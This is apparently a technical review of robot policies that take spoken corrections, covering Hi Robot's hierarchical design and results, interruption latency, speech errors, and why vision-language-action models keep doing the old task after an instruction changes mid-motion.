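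The list of earlier skills keeps the request plausible. If cheese were already on the bread, a person with lactose intolerance would presumably have objected by now. The VLM doesn't receive the later skills, and the operator may well have added cheese ten seconds later. The example is still valid because it teaches only the next step, but this also means that no example directly teaches the policy to reject cheese. The policy has to learn this from the absence of commands to pick up cheese after such requests, helped by whatever it learned about lactose from the web.

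Corrections are harder to generate, because a demonstration without mistakes contains nothing to correct. The table-clearing data consisted of full cleanings, in which operators presumably put every bowl in the bin for dishes. Shi and colleagues also recorded no deliberate errors or recoveries. They contrast this with RACER, a 2024 system that relied on a physics simulator to construct its recoveries. The small movements probably helped provide examples of corrections, since "open gripper" can follow "that's not trash" even if the operator opened the gripper for another reason.

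The researchers trained the high-level policy on the generated examples together with the labelled skills. Training minimized

−Σₖ log p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁, I, ℓ)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the pieces of text in the correct output. This is the usual way to train a language model to predict the next piece of text. The low-level policy learned from the labelled skills and the full demonstrations, without the generated conversations. The robot could therefore learn to respond to new sentences without anyone recording new movements.

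### How well the commands matched what people wanted

Shi and colleagues tested Hi Robot on three robots. A single arm cleared a table, two arms made sandwiches with up to six ingredients, and two arms on a wheeled base collected groceries from a shelf. The prompts changed the usual task, for example by asking for only the "yellowish" things. To clear only the trash, the robot had to treat a paper cup as trash but a reusable plastic cup as a dish. People also interjected during the tasks with instructions like "leave the rest".

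Each method had 20 trials per task. A human rater who did not know which method was running scored the choice of commands (instruction accuracy) and the placement of objects (task progress).

All four methods in the main comparison used π0 to move the robot. The "flat" VLA had no high-level policy and received the user's words directly. Another version used GPT-4o, a VLM that OpenAI released in 2024, as the high-level policy. In the last one, a human expert typed the commands that seemed most likely to succeed. Physical Intelligence published the scores, shown here in percent with instruction accuracy before task progress:

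| Task | Flat VLA | GPT-4o | Hi Robot | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a table | 36 / 61 | 35 / 63 | 74 / 77 | 100 / 82 |
| Making a sandwich | 34 / 42 | 13 / 56 | 83 / 80 | 100 / 92 |
| Collecting groceries | 39 / 28 | 41 / 72 | 72 / 85 | 100 / 93 |
| Average | 36 / 44 | 30 / 64 | 76 / 81 | 100 / 89 |

Hi Robot's average instruction accuracy was 46 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, and the paper bases its claim of an improvement of over 40% on this gap. GPT-4o tended to lose track of the situation once the robot began handling objects. It issued commands to pick up something new while the gripper was full, and sometimes labelled everything "plate" or "spoon". It once produced the command "pick up bermuda triangle", even though the researchers had given it a list of common skills to choose from.

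The flat VLA did not react to interjections. It tended to repeat habits from its training data, such as picking up every object in sight. It reached 61% task progress on the table task because a robot that clears everything will put many objects in the right place by accident. Its instruction accuracy is less certain than the other scores because it produced no commands to check, so the rater had to judge its intention from its movements.

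Methods that do issue commands can also score higher on task progress than on instruction accuracy. In the sandwich task, only 13% of GPT-4o's commands were right, but the robot achieved 56% progress. About a quarter of Hi Robot's commands were wrong, but its progress averaged only eight points below the human expert's. Some of the wrong commands presumably did little harm before the next update replaced them.

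The human expert's results help separate mistakes of interpretation from mistakes of movement. Shi and colleagues conclude that the low-level policy is nearly flawless when a human chooses the commands, and that failures come more from reasoning than from movement. This fits GPT-4o, which fell 36 points short of full progress, since the expert's commands recovered 25 of those points. It fits Hi Robot less well, because Hi Robot fell only 19 points short and the expert recovered just eight of them. The other 11 remained even though the rater judged every one of the expert's commands correct. On the table-bussing task, the expert recovered five of 23 points. With a high-level policy this good, further improvement depends at least as much on how well the arm carries out commands.

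When Shi and colleagues trained the high-level policy without the generated conversations, instruction accuracy fell by 46 points on average and task progress by 39, to roughly the level of the flat VLA. This version still chose commands that suited the images, but it ignored the person's conditions. Asked to clear only the trash, it told the robot to pick up a bowl. When the person said "no, not that", it chose "pick up chopstick", while the full system apologized and opened the gripper. Shi and colleagues regard this reduced version as a more advanced, VLM-based YAY Robot, so the result suggests that a better model alone would not have enabled YAY Robot to interpret such comments.

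A flat VLA, also trained on the generated conversations, had to learn both the language and the movements in a single step. It scored 34 points below Hi Robot on instruction accuracy and 19 points below on task progress. It often reverted to clearing everything and had trouble with mid-task clarifications. Hi Robot may have an advantage here because it processes the request again at every high-level update. But it also uses two models of about three billion parameters each, while the flat VLA uses one, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of a larger system.

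### What the comparisons leave open

These scores cover whole trials, including the opening request. A trial might contain a long request and a single interjection, and a command that fits the opening request counts as much as one that responds to "that's not trash". The results show that Hi Robot follows complicated instructions much better than the alternatives, and the recorded exchanges show that it can respond to interjections. Neither shows how often it interprets interjections correctly.

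GPT-4o is now an old baseline, as is the GPT-4V that YAY Robot tested. The comparison supports the claim that a small VLM trained for the task could beat a much larger general one from 2024, but it gives little evidence of how such a VLM would compare with the general models of late 2026.

*ExpressMM* uses a newer general model, GPT-5.2, as its planner for this job. The planner takes in the transcribed speech, the scene and the conversation history, and writes a new sequence of actions to replace the rest of the old one. The actions are broad, such as following a person or handing over an object, and come with settings for gesture and intensity. Choosing among them requires less knowledge of the details of a grasp than guiding π0 from second to second.

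Hi Robot also had a separate high-level policy for each of its three tasks, trained on separately generated conversations. Shi and colleagues did this to keep the comparisons clear, and they expect that one policy could learn all three. In the tests, the robot could accept "leave the rest" while clearing a table, but the table-clearing policy had not been trained to make sandwiches. The tests therefore covered changes within a task far better than changes from one kind of task to another.

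The two policies learn separately, and neither has any information about the other's abilities beyond the training examples. The high-level policy may keep issuing the command to pick up a slice of cheese even though the low-level policy cannot do it. The high-level policy has no record of the failed attempts, and each new image shows the cheese still in its tray, so picking it up still looks like a sensible next step. Shi and colleagues suggest giving the high-level policy information on how successfully the low-level policy completes each command.

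### Later systems

The VLA described in *π0.5* (2025) performs both jobs with a single model. It first writes a command and then produces movements from it:

p(A, c | I, q, ℓ) = p(A | I, q, c) · p(c | I, q, ℓ)

The person's words still affect the robot's movements only through the command c. To train the command-writing step, expert users steered a robot by language alone, giving it one command after another for an already trained low-level policy to carry out. This partly addresses the problem of separate training, because an expert who sees the robot fail at a command can choose one that works. These sessions made up only about 11% of the high-level examples for mobile robots, but performance dropped significantly without them.

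In tests on household tasks, the complete model did better than the same low-level process with a human expert choosing the commands. The human expert's score in the Hi Robot tests may therefore not be the best possible either. GPT-4, given a list of common commands, did worst, much as GPT-4o did in the Hi Robot tests.

More surprisingly, a version of π0.5 that learned to predict commands during training but did not write any when it ran came second, ahead of even the human expert. Much of the benefit of a high-level policy may come from training on commands rather than producing them. This seems to conflict with Hi Robot's large lead over a flat VLA trained on the same generated conversations, but the requests were different. π0.5 received simple ones like "place the dishes in the sink", and the paper acknowledges that it handles only relatively simple prompts. Writing out the next step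 probably matters more when the person adds conditions or objects partway through.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on making the robot's movements follow a wider range of commands. A person or a learned high-level policy can give the commands, and a person can talk the robot through an unfamiliar task. The researchers tried this by having the robot load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's summary of the work, also titled *π0.7* (2026), reports that the robot made some false starts and completed part of the task when told only to load the sweet potato. It did much better when a person gave it steps such as "open the air fryer". Earlier models did very poorly even with this coaching, because they could not follow the individual steps.

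π0.7 can also receive pictures of the desired result. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grasp the handle, so a separate image-generating model can turn the command into a picture of the scene a few seconds later. It makes a new picture whenever the command changes, or after four seconds. A spoken change of command can thus alter both the text and the picture that guide the arm.

One of the tests resembles the situation behind "that's not trash". In π0.7's training data, as in Hi Robot's, trash went in the trash bin and dishes went in the other bin. Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, and π0.7 followed the request far better than earlier models. A high-level policy that correctly interprets an unusual request needs a low-level policy like this, which can follow instructions that contradict its training data. But the coaching and the reversed task both used explicit instructions,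 so neither tested whether the robot could infer the next step from a comment.

*VITA-E* extends a different step, deciding what kind of response a sentence needs. The system runs two copies of its model so one can listen while the other controls the robot. The listening copy begins its output with a marker that makes the robot speak, act or halt. The robot answers a question such as "what do you see?" aloud while its arm continues the task. If the person gives a new task instead, the active copy loses control of the robot.

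Like Hi Robot, VITA-E was trained on synthetic interruptions. It built its training examples from recordings of uninterrupted tasks, inserting "Stop!" at random points and setting the correct response to the halt marker with a short confirmation. Before this training, the underlying model never responded correctly to an emergency stop, and afterwards it always did. Its accuracy on requests that it could carry out rose from 10% or less to 95%. Its accuracy at recognizing that a task was complete was lower, at 60%. When the robot failed to switch tasks, it had usually mistaken the new request for conversation and answered aloud without changing what it was doing.

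Hi Robot also depends on the transcript. If Whisper transcribes "that's not trash" as "that's now trash", the high-level policy can't check the audio. *Late Breaking Results* (2026) describes a model that takes in speech directly, which avoids transcription errors and delay. It responded three times faster and had a competitive success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. These tasks don't test whether the model would interpret an interjection better.

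Even a perfect transcript may not identify the object a person means. Hi Robot could interpret "that" because the bowl was in the gripper, but "not that one" is much less clear when the robot is reaching towards three identical cups. *Gaze2Act* (2026) adds the direction of the person's gaze for cases where someone wants one of several identical objects, a particular spot on an object, or a new target while the robot is already moving.

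## How soon does an interruption take effect?

When a person says "That's not trash," Hi Robot's high-level policy runs as soon as the transcript arrives, but the arm may carry the bowl further before it responds. The person first has to notice the mistake and speak. The system then has to detect the end of the sentence, transcribe it and choose a command, and the arm may have to finish its current action chunk. Researchers have timed several of these steps, though on different robots.

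### Before the robot has the words

YAY Robot allowed two seconds for human reaction time when it saved corrections for training. People spend part of that time judging whether the robot has made a mistake. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) examines 39 encounters with a coffee-making robot outside the laboratory, in which people experienced 43 errors. Some people also mistook correct behaviour for an error, such as when the robot gripped a cup tightly or picked up two cups to keep the outside from getting too hot. Correcting the robot at those moments would have interrupted a task that was going well.

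Most systems wait until the person has finished speaking before responding. *EarlyCommit* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of a 21-word request for a red cup that also describes where the cup is and where to bring it. If there is only one red cup on the table, a human helper can start reaching after the sixth word. The other 15 words take more than four seconds to say. Corrections are usually shorter. At the same pace, "that's not trash" takes about 0.8 seconds.

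The system also has to decide whether a silence is the end of the sentence or only a pause. *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (2026) lists this problem, known as endpointing, among the ways to make robots more responsive. If the system waits too briefly, it cuts people off, but waiting longer delays every response. The robot arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) avoids having to guess by acting only on commands that end with the word "execute", but this means the user has to say an extra word.

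A robot could instead start before the sentence ends. The dialogue robot in *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation in a Real-World Dialogue Robot* (2026) was ready to prepare an opening remark early in 58% of cases, but the remark didn't always fit. When someone asked "Where is UNIQLO?", the robot replied "Are you looking for something?" Moving too early could do more harm than speaking too early, because the robot might act on "put it in the bin" before hearing "for dishes". Khan's system therefore decides after each word which object the person means and whether it is safe to move towards it yet. The user sets the error rate.

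Few papers measure transcription time separately. In *MRPoS* (2026), a system for directing a mobile robot by pointing and speaking, transcription and language model processing together took one to two seconds.

### From a transcript to a new movement

A workshop version of the Hi Robot paper includes inference times that the main version leaves out. On a consumer graphics card, Shi and colleagues measured 47 milliseconds for the high-level policy to process its input and 13.2 milliseconds for a step of writing. If each step produces one piece of text, a command of n pieces takes about

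t = 47 + 13.2n milliseconds

or 179 milliseconds for ten pieces. The low-level policy needs another 73 milliseconds to predict a chunk, or 86 if it runs on a separate computer over WiFi. Hi Robot's two models therefore account for only about a quarter of a second.

Other systems take longer. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), the robot changed its motion an average of 1.7 seconds after the person finished speaking. The language model took 1.3 seconds of this and the motion planner took 0.4. *MOMO* (2026) describes an industrial system that took 15.4 seconds at a trade fair. Its developers cut this to two or three seconds by rewriting the software in a faster programming language, so most of the original delay had come from the surrounding software. The system in *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via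 Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026) took about 30 seconds from instruction to movement because two reasoning models worked on each instruction in turn. Models that skipped the reasoning took only a few seconds but were less reliable.

Even when the new command is ready, the arm may be partway through a chunk of movements. In *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this the blind execution interval, because nothing the robot sees or hears during it can affect those movements. On their Franka arm, each chunk ran for about 2.1 seconds, and other delays brought the interval to about 2.3 seconds.

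They also tested interruptions in simulation by playing the spoken command "reset" at a random moment, after which the robot had to abandon its task and return to its starting pose. π0.5 did so in 74 of 100 trials when it received a transcript, and in 9 when it received no sound. HEAR, their own system, keeps a running memory of the audio during a chunk and succeeded in 88. The simulation included no processing delay, so faster computers would not have prevented these failures. In some of them, the policy may have received the word in time but failed to act on it.

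A robot can update more often or discard the rest of a chunk, but the new movements may not join smoothly onto the old ones. Nie and colleagues warn that frequent replanning can make the motion jerky, and that the extra motor noise makes it harder for the robot to hear. To join chunks smoothly, Physical Intelligence adapted image inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. In its technique, called real-time chunking, the policy fills in the next chunk to match the movements that the arm will make while the policy is still computing. The technique works with π0 and π0.5 without retraining, but it is meant to remove pauses within a task, and a correction may require a sharper break from the old movement.

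### How far the arm travels

Suppose the arm is carrying the bowl towards the trash at a steady 0.25 metres per second. In the table, the speaking time comes from Khan's example and the inference times are rounded from Hi Robot. The other times are assumptions, including a chunk length of 0.8 seconds, which leaves an average of 0.4 seconds to run when the new command arrives.

| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
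|---|---|---|
| Noticing the mistake and starting to speak | 0.7 s | 17.5 cm |
| Saying "that's not trash" | 0.8 s | 20 cm |
| Detecting the end of the sentence | 0.5 s | 12.5 cm |
| Transcribing it | 0.3 s | 7.5 cm |
| Choosing a command | 0.2 s | 5 cm |
| Finishing the current chunk | 0.4 s | 10 cm |
| Predicting new movements | 0.1 s | 2.5 cm |
| Total | 3.0 s | 75 cm |

The last five steps begin when the person stops speaking and take 1.5 seconds. At 0.25 metres per second, the arm travels 37.5 centimetres in that time. If the robot discards the rest of the chunk, the delay falls to 1.1 seconds and the distance to 27.5 centimetres.

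Discarding the rest of the current chunk matters more when chunks are long. With the 2.1-second chunks on the Franka arm, an average of 1.05 seconds remrains when a command arrives, so the arm would travel about 54 centimetres after the sentence ends. If the command arrived just as a chunk began, the arm would travel 80 centimetres. Discarding the chunk would reduce both distances to 27.5 centimetres.

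Half of the three-second total passes before the person has finished speaking, and faster models can't shorten that half. Since Hi Robot's skills last one to three seconds, the skill the person objected to may end before the correction takes effect.

A robot can respond much faster to a single word that has its own detector. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted arm on which "stop" bypasses the language model and goes straight to the arm's controller. The arm halted in all 20 trials, with a median of 0.21 seconds between the end of the word and the last joint movement. At 0.25 metres per second, the arm would travel about five centimetres in that time. However, the command doesn't specify what the robot should do with the bowl.

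### How VITA-E interrupts an action

A large model that is producing movements may be unable to process a new sentence until it finishes its current computation. *VITA-E* avoids this wait with a second copy of the model that receives the person's words and the current camera image.

When the person says "stop", the listening copy interrupts the active one, which stops generating movements and sends the robot a final command to halt. If the person gives a new task, the listening copy interrupts the active one, then becomes the active copy and carries out the task itself.

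Before the robot starts a new task, the system reverses the movements it recorded during the old one, starting with the latest, until the robot is back in its initial pose. This means the policy doesn't have to start a task from an unfamiliar position, but it takes time. A robot that has been reaching for four seconds would need about four more to return at the same speed. The person would see it respond quickly but might wait several seconds for it to begin the new task. The developers plan to look for smoother transitions.

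In three sets of 30 trials on a humanoid robot, VITA-E made all 30 emergency stops, switched tasks successfully 28 times, and stopped speaking all 30 times someone interrupted it. These are good results, though 30 successes out of 30 are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. The researchers didn't run the same tests on other systems because the models they had compared on ordinary tasks lacked a similar ability to handle interruptions.

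*VITA-E* calls the emergency stop instantaneous but reports no stopping time. The closest measurement is for spoken replies, which took an average of 2.26 seconds over ten tests. A stop should be quicker because the halt marker is the first thing the model writes.

### Does Hi Robot have to finish its current step?

Shi and colleagues' Hi Robot paper says that an intervention immediately triggers a new choice of command. *VITA-E* disagrees, stating that a new instruction has to wait until Hi Robot completes its current atomic step. If so, a person who objected at the start of a three-second skill would have to wait the full three seconds. *VITA-E* did not test Hi Robot, however, and *ExpressMM*, from another group, agrees with the Hi Robot paper.

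However, Shi and colleagues describe only when the robot chooses a new command. They don't specify whether the arm discards the chunk in progress, or how long the arm takes to change its movement after a person finishes a sentence. *VITA-E* also makes the weaker claim that earlier systems must finish either the current action or the current inference cycle before they process a new instruction. Hi Robot may well have a short wait of this kind.

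The exchange about the bowl can't show how soon an interruption takes effect, because the robot had already picked up the bowl when the person spoke. A better test would interrupt Hi Robot halfway through a reach and record when the person speaks and when the robot's movement changes.

### Misheard words and remarks meant for someone else

Speech recognition is accurate for short commands in favourable conditions. In a test of the system that waits for "execute", three people each spoke 30 commands, and recognition was 97.9% accurate on average. The only errors were in longer instructions with several steps, which is encouraging for corrections of three or four words.

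Speech is harder to recognize in homes. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) reports that televisions, radios and overlapping conversations interfere with distant microphones, and that recognition is still less accurate for older people, especially if their speech is monotone or hesitant. Some of the people who would benefit most from a household robot may therefore have the most trouble correcting it.

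A language model can repair some transcription errors. When *MRPoS* transcribed part of an instruction as "facing a Tish box", its language model could still infer what the person meant. Errors that produce a plausible sentence, such as "that's now trash", are harder to repair.

A transcript can also lose the speaker's meaning even when every word is correct. In another simulated test by Nie and colleagues, a robot lifted one of two identical bottles and heard either "Yes!", meaning it had the right one, or "Yes?", meaning it should switch. HEAR, which processes the sound itself, succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 70% for π0.5 with a transcript.

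The robot must also work out whether a remark is meant for it. *VoiceGuard* requires a wake phrase, "Hey Rudi", before any request except "stop" or "pause". This keeps nearby conversation from reaching the language model, but saying the two extra words would take about half a second, in which the robot in the example above would travel 13 centimetres. After the wake phrase, the language model can still classify a remark to a caregiver as requiring no action, or generate a question about what "that" means in "bring that".

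Xiao and Cossovich tested this with 40 supported requests and 20 utterances that were ambiguous or not meant for the robot. The system handled 55 of the 60 correctly. One of the researchers spoke all of them, so other voices might produce more errors. The stop trials measured whether the arm halted when it should, but not how often it might halt because a caregiver said "stop" to somebody else.

People can adapt to a robot that might respond to anything it hears. In a conversation analysed in *Everything Counts* (2025), a man spoke more loudly, slowly and clearly to the robot than to his companion, who kept quiet while he addressed it. Someone who suddenly sees a robot about to throw away a bowl may not be so careful.

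Developers of voice assistants face a similar problem. *DuplexAct* (2026) tests whether an assistant stops talking when the user interrupts it but continues when the user asks someone else to switch off a projector or when a stranger is talking in the background. The model in *DuplexSLA* (2026) processes sound in 160-millisecond slices and distinguishes an interruption from a brief acknowledgement such as "You are right", which doesn't stop its speech. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system that handles interruptions on a real robot, where it coordinates speech with gestures. A robot doing physical work must also choose whether to keep moving, since a remark may be a reason to stop only its speech. VITA-E got this choice wrong in its two failures to switch tasks, when it treated a new task as conversation.

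A robot can also change more than the person asked for. The language model in *MOMO* interpreted 80–100% of commands as intended, depending on the type of change. Its most common mistake was to change the robot's path as requested but also alter the robot's speed.

Small error rates add up when a person has to speak several times. In *OpenZilo* (2026), ten people started a mobile robot by voice, then directed it through four turns and a final stop. With spoken directions, all six steps worked in 32 of 50 attempts. A success rate of about 93% at each step would produce that result. With smart-ring gestures, all six worked in 35 of 50 attempts, but a difference of three is too small to show that speech was the problem.

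## Why do robots often continue the old task after a new instruction?

A new instruction may not change what the arm does even if it reaches the motor policy in time. Li and colleagues asked π0.5 to put a can of alphabet soup in a basket, in a simulated scene with several groceries. While the arm was reaching for the soup, they replaced the instruction with one to fetch the salad dressing. When they made the change at control step 8, the robot fetched the dressing in 7 of 10 trials. When they made it at step 16, the robot fetched the dressing only once, and in seven trials it still put the soup in the basket, although the dressing was in plain view.

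A control step is one small movement command. The test used the simulated LIBERO tasks. LIBERO videos in *DERAIL* (2026), a separate study of the same problem, show 20 steps per second. If the simulator itself runs at that rate, step 8 comes 0.4 seconds into the task and step 16 comes 0.8 seconds in. The times below also assume this rate.

Li and colleagues call this effect the "instruction black hole". It can begin before the robot moves. The reverse change, from dressing to soup, worked in only one of ten trials even at step 0, because the policy never followed requests for the soup in that scene.

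### How early the cut-off comes

Li and colleagues took most of their measurements in a scene with two identical black bowls, one on a stove and one on a wooden cabinet. The robot has to put one of them on a plate, and only the instruction specifies which. When the instruction stayed the same throughout, π0 succeeded in 115 of 120 trials and π0.5 in all 120. The researchers then changed the instruction partway through, testing changes at every fifth step from 0 to 80. Each entry in the table covers 40 trials and combines changes in both directions.

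| New instruction at | π0 fetched the new bowl | π0.5 fetched the new bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Step 5 (0.25 s) | 36 | 39 |
| Step 10 (0.5 s) | 11 | 18 |
| Step 15 (0.75 s) | 0 | 2 |

Later changes almost never worked. π0 succeeded once in 560 trials when the instruction changed at step 15 or later, and π0.5 never succeeded in 520 trials when it changed at step 20 or later. Li and colleagues put the cut-off at step 10, where success first falls to half its starting value or less. The gripper closes on the bowl much later, at a median of 37 to 51 steps, or about 1.9 to 2.6 seconds. For well over a second before the grasp, the arm is still moving freely but a new instruction has almost no effect.

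When the instruction changed between steps 12 and 42, π0.5 completed the old task in 71.9% of 160 trials, froze in 26.9% and completed the new task in 1.2%. π0 completed the old task in 49.4% of its 160 trials and froze in the other 50.6%. "Froze" means that the robot finished neither task before time ran out, so it includes robots that turned towards the new bowl too late.

Unfinished action chunks explain very little of why robots continue the old task. At most four steps of the old chunk remained when the instruction changed, and discarding them raised π0.5's success rate only from 1.2% to 3.8%.

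The cut-off comes much later if the new instruction changes only the destination. In LIBERO-Goal, a group of ten tasks set in one kitchen scene, π0.5 switched to a different object in 12 of 48 trials at step 20, 7 of 48 at step 40 and 1 of 48 at step 60. When the bowl stayed the same but its destination changed from the plate to the stove, or the reverse, π0.5 succeeded in all 48 trials up to step 40 and in 14 of 16 at step 60. It failed at step 80, when the arm was already carrying the bowl to the old destination. The cut-off therefore depends on what the arm has done so far, and an arm still reaching for the bowl has not begun to move towards either destination.

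### When the robot's position reveals its task

Li and colleagues trace the problem to demonstrations that each have one instruction. Early in a demonstration, the robot could be starting any of several tasks, so the policy needs the instruction to predict the next movement. Once the arm is heading for the stove, for example, the images alone show which task it is doing. They use the term "committed region" for the states in which the robot's position already reveals its task.

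More precisely, let s be everything the policy receives apart from the instruction, such as the images, the joint positions and the robot's recent movements. The committed region C is

C = {s : p(ℓ | s) = 1 for some instruction ℓ}

where p(ℓ | s) is the probability, in the training data, that state s comes with instruction ℓ. For a state in C, call its only instruction g(s).

Their Proposition 1 concerns what training can detect in this region. Take any policy π, and construct a second policy π′ that ignores the instruction inside C:

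π′(A | s, ℓ) = π(A | s, g(s)) if s is in C, and π(A | s, ℓ) otherwise

The proposition is that the two policies have the same training loss, J(π′) = J(π). They are identical outside C, and every training example inside C has the instruction g(s), so they predict the same movements for every example. They differ only when a state in C comes with some other instruction, which never happens in the training data but does happen when a person changes the task while the arm is moving.

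The argument doesn't depend on how the loss compares predicted and demonstrated movements. It covers the losses used to train π0 and π0.5, and it would also apply to YAY Robot's L1 loss.

### The two bowls, worked through

Suppose a policy learns from 50 demonstrations for each bowl. Each demonstration lasts 100 steps. From step 10 onwards, the arm's position shows which bowl it is heading for.

At step 0, the images are the same in all 100 demonstrations. A policy that ignored the instruction could only guess between the bowls, so its loss would be higher than that of a policy that used the instruction. Training therefore favours using the instruction at this step.

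In all 50 demonstrations where the gripper is approaching the stove by step 20, the instruction is to fetch the bowl on the stove. The rule "keep going towards the nearest bowl" therefore predicts all of these movements correctly without using the instruction. If someone asks for the bowl on the cabinet at this point, a policy that has learned this rule will continue to the stove.

Only 1,000 of the 10,000 time steps in this dataset, those before step 10 in each demonstration, train the policy to use the instruction. Another 100 demonstrations of the same kind would double both numbers, but none would show the gripper near the stove while the instruction named the cabinet. Li and colleagues therefore argue that a larger dataset can't solve the problem unless it contains different instructions for the same state.

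The bowls also show why a person would struggle to correct the robot in time. Someone watching can't tell that the robot has chosen the wrong bowl until the arm heads towards it, and by then the policy no longer depends on the instruction. Even saying "that's not trash" takes 0.8 seconds, which is longer than the whole period in which these policies reliably responded to a change. Physical robots may move more slowly than the simulated arm, but a slower arm would also take longer to reveal its target.

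Proposition 1 shows that a policy can ignore the instruction without increasing its training loss, but not that it will learn to do so. For that, Li and colleagues rely on earlier findings that neural networks tend to learn the simplest sufficient cue. They also tested when the task becomes identifiable from the images, by training a simple classifier to guess it from the model's image features, computed with the instruction left blank. At step 0, the classifier couldn't tell the two bowl tasks apart. At step 10, it was right 96% of the time for π0 and 100% for π0.5. New instructions also stopped working at step 10.

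In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) reached a similar diagnosis earlier in the year and tried training with more demonstrations on a real arm. They trained π0.5 further on single-task demonstrations from a model kitchen, which raised its average success on four tasks from 21% to 90%. They report that successful changes between tasks rose from 7% to only 33%, although the individual results in their table average 24% before and 40% after. On either set of figures the extra demonstrations helped somewhat, which is unsurprising because the robot could hardly do most of the tasks before. However, it was still much worse at switching to a task than at doing it from the start.

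### The words still register, but they don't steer the arm

A policy that ignores an instruction might have stopped processing the words, or it might process them without acting on them. Li and colleagues measured how far the new instruction redirects the arm:

ρ = ⟨Δ, d⟩ / ‖d‖²

Δ is the change in the policy's predicted movement when the new instruction replaces the old one, and d is the change the new task requires. The dot product ⟨Δ, d⟩ measures only the part of Δ in the direction of d. A value of 1 means the arm redirects fully, and 0 means the new instruction makes no useful difference.

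For π0.5 in the scene with the bowls, ρ was 0.93 at the start, 0.42 at step 10, 0.01 at step 20 and 0.13 at step 30. At step 30, the part of the model that produces movements still gave the instruction 92% of its initial attention, which is the weight the network assigns to the words when computing its output. In one trial examined in detail, "cabinet" was still the word with the most attention. But by then, changing the instruction shifted only 6% of the model's attention over the main camera image, compared with 16% at the start. Artificially increasing the attention to the new words raised the success rate to 5% at most.

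For π0, ρ stayed at around 0.4 during the approach and grasp, yet the model completed none of the 160 changes between steps 12 and 42. An arm that makes 40% of the necessary turn may reach neither bowl, which could be why π0 froze more often than π0.5.

In *Causeway*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in π0.5 and two other VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5. A new instruction always changed how the model represented the text, but its effect on the movement fell 10- to 100-fold as the gripper neared the object. *DERAIL* narrows down where π0.5 loses the distinction between instructions. Between steps 10 and 25 of a reach for a wine bottle, the differences among four instructions shrank only slightly in the model's language component, but fell to less than a fifth of their earlier size in the component that produces movements.

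These results favour different remedies. Li and colleagues' Wormhole moves the arm to a position from which the policy will do the new task, while *DERAIL* proposes Counterfactual Action Steering, which amplifies whatever effect the new instruction still has.

### Five policies and 90 changes of task

*DERAIL* tested a wider range of models: three VLAs and two world-action models, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, which build on models that learn to predict how a scene will change. It used all 90 ordered pairs of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks and discarded the old action chunk and any stored context at each task change. The table gives the percentage of new tasks each policy completed.

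| Policy | Step 10 (0.5 s) | Step 15 (0.75 s) | Step 20 (1 s) | Step 25 (1.25 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1 | 22.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| π0 | 72.2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 13.3 |
| π0.5 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 52.2 | 34.4 |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2 | 56.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4 | 82.2 | 67.8 | 58.9 |

Success falls more gradually here than with the two bowls, partly because some of the 90 pairs involve the same object. The policies also differ widely. At step 25, LingBot-VA still completed more than half of the new tasks, while OpenVLA-OFT completed only about an eighth. Proposition 1 can't explain these differences because it applies to any policy trained on such data. How much a policy comes to ignore the instruction must also depend on its design and earlier training.

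A second experiment in *DERAIL* found that the arm's position alone was enough to cause the failure, without any memory of an old task. In another simulator, CALVIN, the researchers placed the arm partway towards a coloured block or a button and gave the policy only an instruction for a different target. The five policies succeeded in 0.4% to 9.6% of trials when the arm started about halfway along the path, and in less than 1% when it started near the end.

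### Taking away the images or the words

*DERAIL* also replaced one input at a time while the policies carried out ordinary LIBERO tasks. When a blank image replaced the camera views, every policy's average success rate fell from 94–99% to less than 2%. When "remain still" replaced the instruction, π0 completed 19.3% of the original tasks and the other four policies completed between 46.0% and 60.3%.

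A blank image is a much more drastic change than an unsuitable sentence, so the comparison doesn't show that images matter more than words in general. These policies had also not been trained to remain still. It is more informative that they could complete a task nobody had named. In three of the four groups of tasks, the scene often reveals the task. In LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, the policies completed only 1.6% to 12.8% of tasks without the proper instruction. If the opening image identifies the task, the committed region covers almost the whole demonstration, and a policy can learn to act without the words from the first step. This probably also explains why the robot didn't fetch the soup.

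OpenVLA-OFT seems to continue a grasp mainly because its cameras show a gripper close to an object. In another test, the researchers changed the instruction to "remain still" while the robot was partway through its approach to a bowl. The robot still lifted the bowl in all 20 trials. It also did so in 17 of 20 trials when they masked the plate where the bowl was supposed to go and everything else except the robot and the bowl. When they hid the robot from the main camera and froze the wrist camera's view, it never lifted the bowl.

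### Policies that fail to remain still

For a fairer test of stopping, *DERAIL* trained OpenVLA-OFT on the instruction "remain still," using 100 added recordings in which the arm stayed where it was for 20 steps, starting from positions across the workspace. It then interrupted each of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks at five moments, from step 5 to step 25.

The robot kept moving after the instruction changed. Over the next 20 steps, the gripper travelled an average of 7.9 centimetres. After 100 steps, or about five seconds, it had travelled 41 centimetres and was 23 centimetres from its position at the time of the change. In all 50 trials it ended at least 10 centimetres from that position, which is too far to be a slight tremor.

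This result is harder to explain with Proposition 1, because the new recordings did include a different instruction for states in which the robot would otherwise have been moving. The proposition implies that a policy needs such examples but doesn't specify how many, and 100 short recordings may have been too few. No trial began with the instruction "remain still", so it is also unclear whether the policy had learned the phrase and failed to apply it during a task, or had hardly learned it at all.

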